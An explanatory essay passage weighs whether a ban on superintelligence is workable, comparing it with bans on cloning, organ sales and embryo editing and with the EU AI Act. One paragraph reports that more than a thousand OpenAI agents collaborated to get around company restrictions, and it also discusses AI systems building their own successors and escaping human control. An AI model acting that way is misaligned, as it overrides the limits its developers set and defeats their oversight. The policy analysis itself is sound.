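For now, large training projects are hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest features on those chips. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. The trade in kidneys never depended on so few suppliers. ControlAI's draft takes advantage of this concentration of suppliers by requiring the main providers of computing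 power to keep a register of their customers.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is training there. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how countries could check one another's compliance with limits on AI. They proposed security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on staff, such as whistleblower programmes. They concluded that verification could eventually work, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

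Developers can also miss what their own systems are doing. In July more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. A company could also violate a ban on superintelligence without selling anything, so the ban would need inspectors with access to unreleased models.

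### Profits and the companies' own proposals

The money at stake is far greater than in any of the earlier cases. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which calls it the largest such offering in history. Even Takala and Häyry's rejected estimate of the yearly benefit of cloning was smaller. Companies already earn money from existing models, so not all of the investment depends on superintelligence. But a ban would limit how far they could improve those models, and investors would probably value the companies less.

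Yet on 30 November the leading companies asked governments to restrain them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress should regulate the pace of AI. He wants mandatory risk assessments, audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He would also let regulators block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability if the safeguards were inadequate. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement.

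Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of this rule and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's proposal is less specific. It gives no number for how far AI may exceed human ability and names no one to enforce the limit.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. He is right about the cost, and Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too. But self-interest does not explain everything, since Anthropic and OpenAI have also delayed work on their own models. OpenAI said that it lost ground to competitors because of a pause in September.

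The companies' requests make some regulation more likely, much as support from gene therapy organisations helps the ban on editing embryos. They do much less to help a permanent ban on superintelligence, which neither company wants. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Miotti, ControlAI's founder, thinks that slowing down would do nothing about the danger of extinction. The two camps could block each other, as governments did when they could not agree on the scope of a cloning treaty.

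### Travel, breaches and substitutes

A national ban on surrogacy can protect women at home even if some couples go abroad, but a national ban on superintelligence would achieve much less. If the technology is as dangerous as ControlAI believes, Britain would not be safe if another country built it. Both bills therefore direct governments to seek an international ban.

Developers could not move a large data centre quickly, but they could build the next one elsewhere, and China already has capable AI companies. A finished model is easier to move because it is a set of files, which a thief could copy. Governments can restrict exports of advanced chips, an advantage they lacked against foreign fertility clinics, and the American bill lists export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence abroad.

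The earlier bans could survive violations. He Jiankui's experiment led China to tighten its law, and the ban on organ sales continues despite a black market. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that the first violation could put the technology permanently beyond human control. If a ban had to prevent every violation, even the one on heritable genome editing would have failed, since one scientist working with a few colleagues broke it.

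This is why both bills also restrict precursors. If prosecutors caught a company automating its AI research, they might stop it before anything irreversible happened. People who expect slower progress are less worried about a single breach. Amodei argues that well-built AI will be among the best defences against dangerous AI. If he is right, other systems might contain an illegal one. Nobody has tested this, or could safely test it, against an AI much more capable than the defenders.

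Supporters of a ban say the world could give up superintelligence and keep nearly everything people want from AI. Miotti would not restrict other AI development for defence, science and the economy, and Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool. Such AI would be a better substitute for superintelligence than dialysis is for a kidney transplant. Specialised systems like AlphaFold may be enough to provide many of the medical and scientific benefits.

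But improving the permitted systems could also lead towards the forbidden one. A model that gets better at finding flaws in software becomes more useful to attackers as well as defenders. Under ControlAI's draft, a court would presume a substantial risk if a company's work had materially improved a model's ability to hack, so a company selling better security software might have to defend itself against a charge that carries a life sentence. Treatments that edit a patient's own cells also improve the tools for editing embryos. But a doctor cannot edit an embryo by treating patients a little better, whereas a developer might reach superintelligence through a series of small improvements to a lawful product.

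### The case against any ban

Sceptics say that a ban would harm sick people. Amodei, who was a biologist before he worked on AI, expects AI to bring great advances in medicine. If he is right, a permanent ban could leave people to die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. The ban on cloning children causes no comparable suffering. Supporters can reply that less capable AI might find many of the same cures, though more slowly. They could also accept a moratorium, which would delay the benefits without ruling them out.

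Another objection is that a country obeying the ban would lose to one that ignored it. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Trump describes AI as a race that America is winning. This objection assumes that the winner would control what it built. Hunt argued in the Lords that the United States, China and Britain all have an interest in not losing control of their military systems and infrastructure. If nobody can control superintelligence, being first is no advantage. Governments are therefore unlikely to agree on a ban while they disagree about whether control is possible.

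A ban could also be premature. Tarassenko cited the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks superintelligence is a long way off and that developers will not reach it by improving today's language models. If he is right, a narrow ban would do little harm, because nobody could do what it forbids. But the restrictions on precursors would still burden useful work for years, perhaps to prevent a danger that would arise from a quite different technology.

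Enforcing a ban would create its own dangers. Officials would need to know who uses large amounts of computing power and what for, and they would have access to some of the most valuable secrets in the economy. A government could abuse that power or use the confiscated technology itself. ControlAI's draft offers some protection by limiting the use of information from the registers to enforcing the law, binding the Crown as well as private companies, and requiring courts to order the destruction of forfeited models unless they are needed as evidence. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on a government prosecuting its own officials, and other countries might not adopt them.

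### AI practices that the EU already bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and its preamble gives respect for human dignity as one reason for the bans. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited social scoring, which means using a person's behaviour or character to justify unfair treatment in an unrelated setting. It also prohibits collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or students. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

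On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply further bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A realistic fake image of a woman undressed is a worse violation than a crude one, so the case for these bans does not depend on the software being unreliable.

Other parts of Article 5 are closer to risk-based rules. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public to identify people in some serious cases, such as a search for a kidnapped child. EU lawmakers balanced dignity against other interests, which German judges refuse to do under Article 1 of the Basic Law.

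There is little evidence yet of how well these bans work, and no fine under Article 5 appears to be public. An earlier case shows the difficulty of enforcing such rules against foreign companies. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million under older privacy law for building a database of faces. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

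A dispute in Hungary shows how a technical distinction can weaken a ban. In 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition against people who attended prohibited Pride marches. Campaigners argued that this violated Article 5, but the article bans only "real-time" identification. The legal question was therefore whether the police compared the images quickly enough to count as real-time.

All these prohibitions leave companies free to build more capable AI. They restrict what someone may do to another person, and the person affected, such as a man whose face is in a database, can complain to a regulator. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop developers before their work had affected anyone who could complain.
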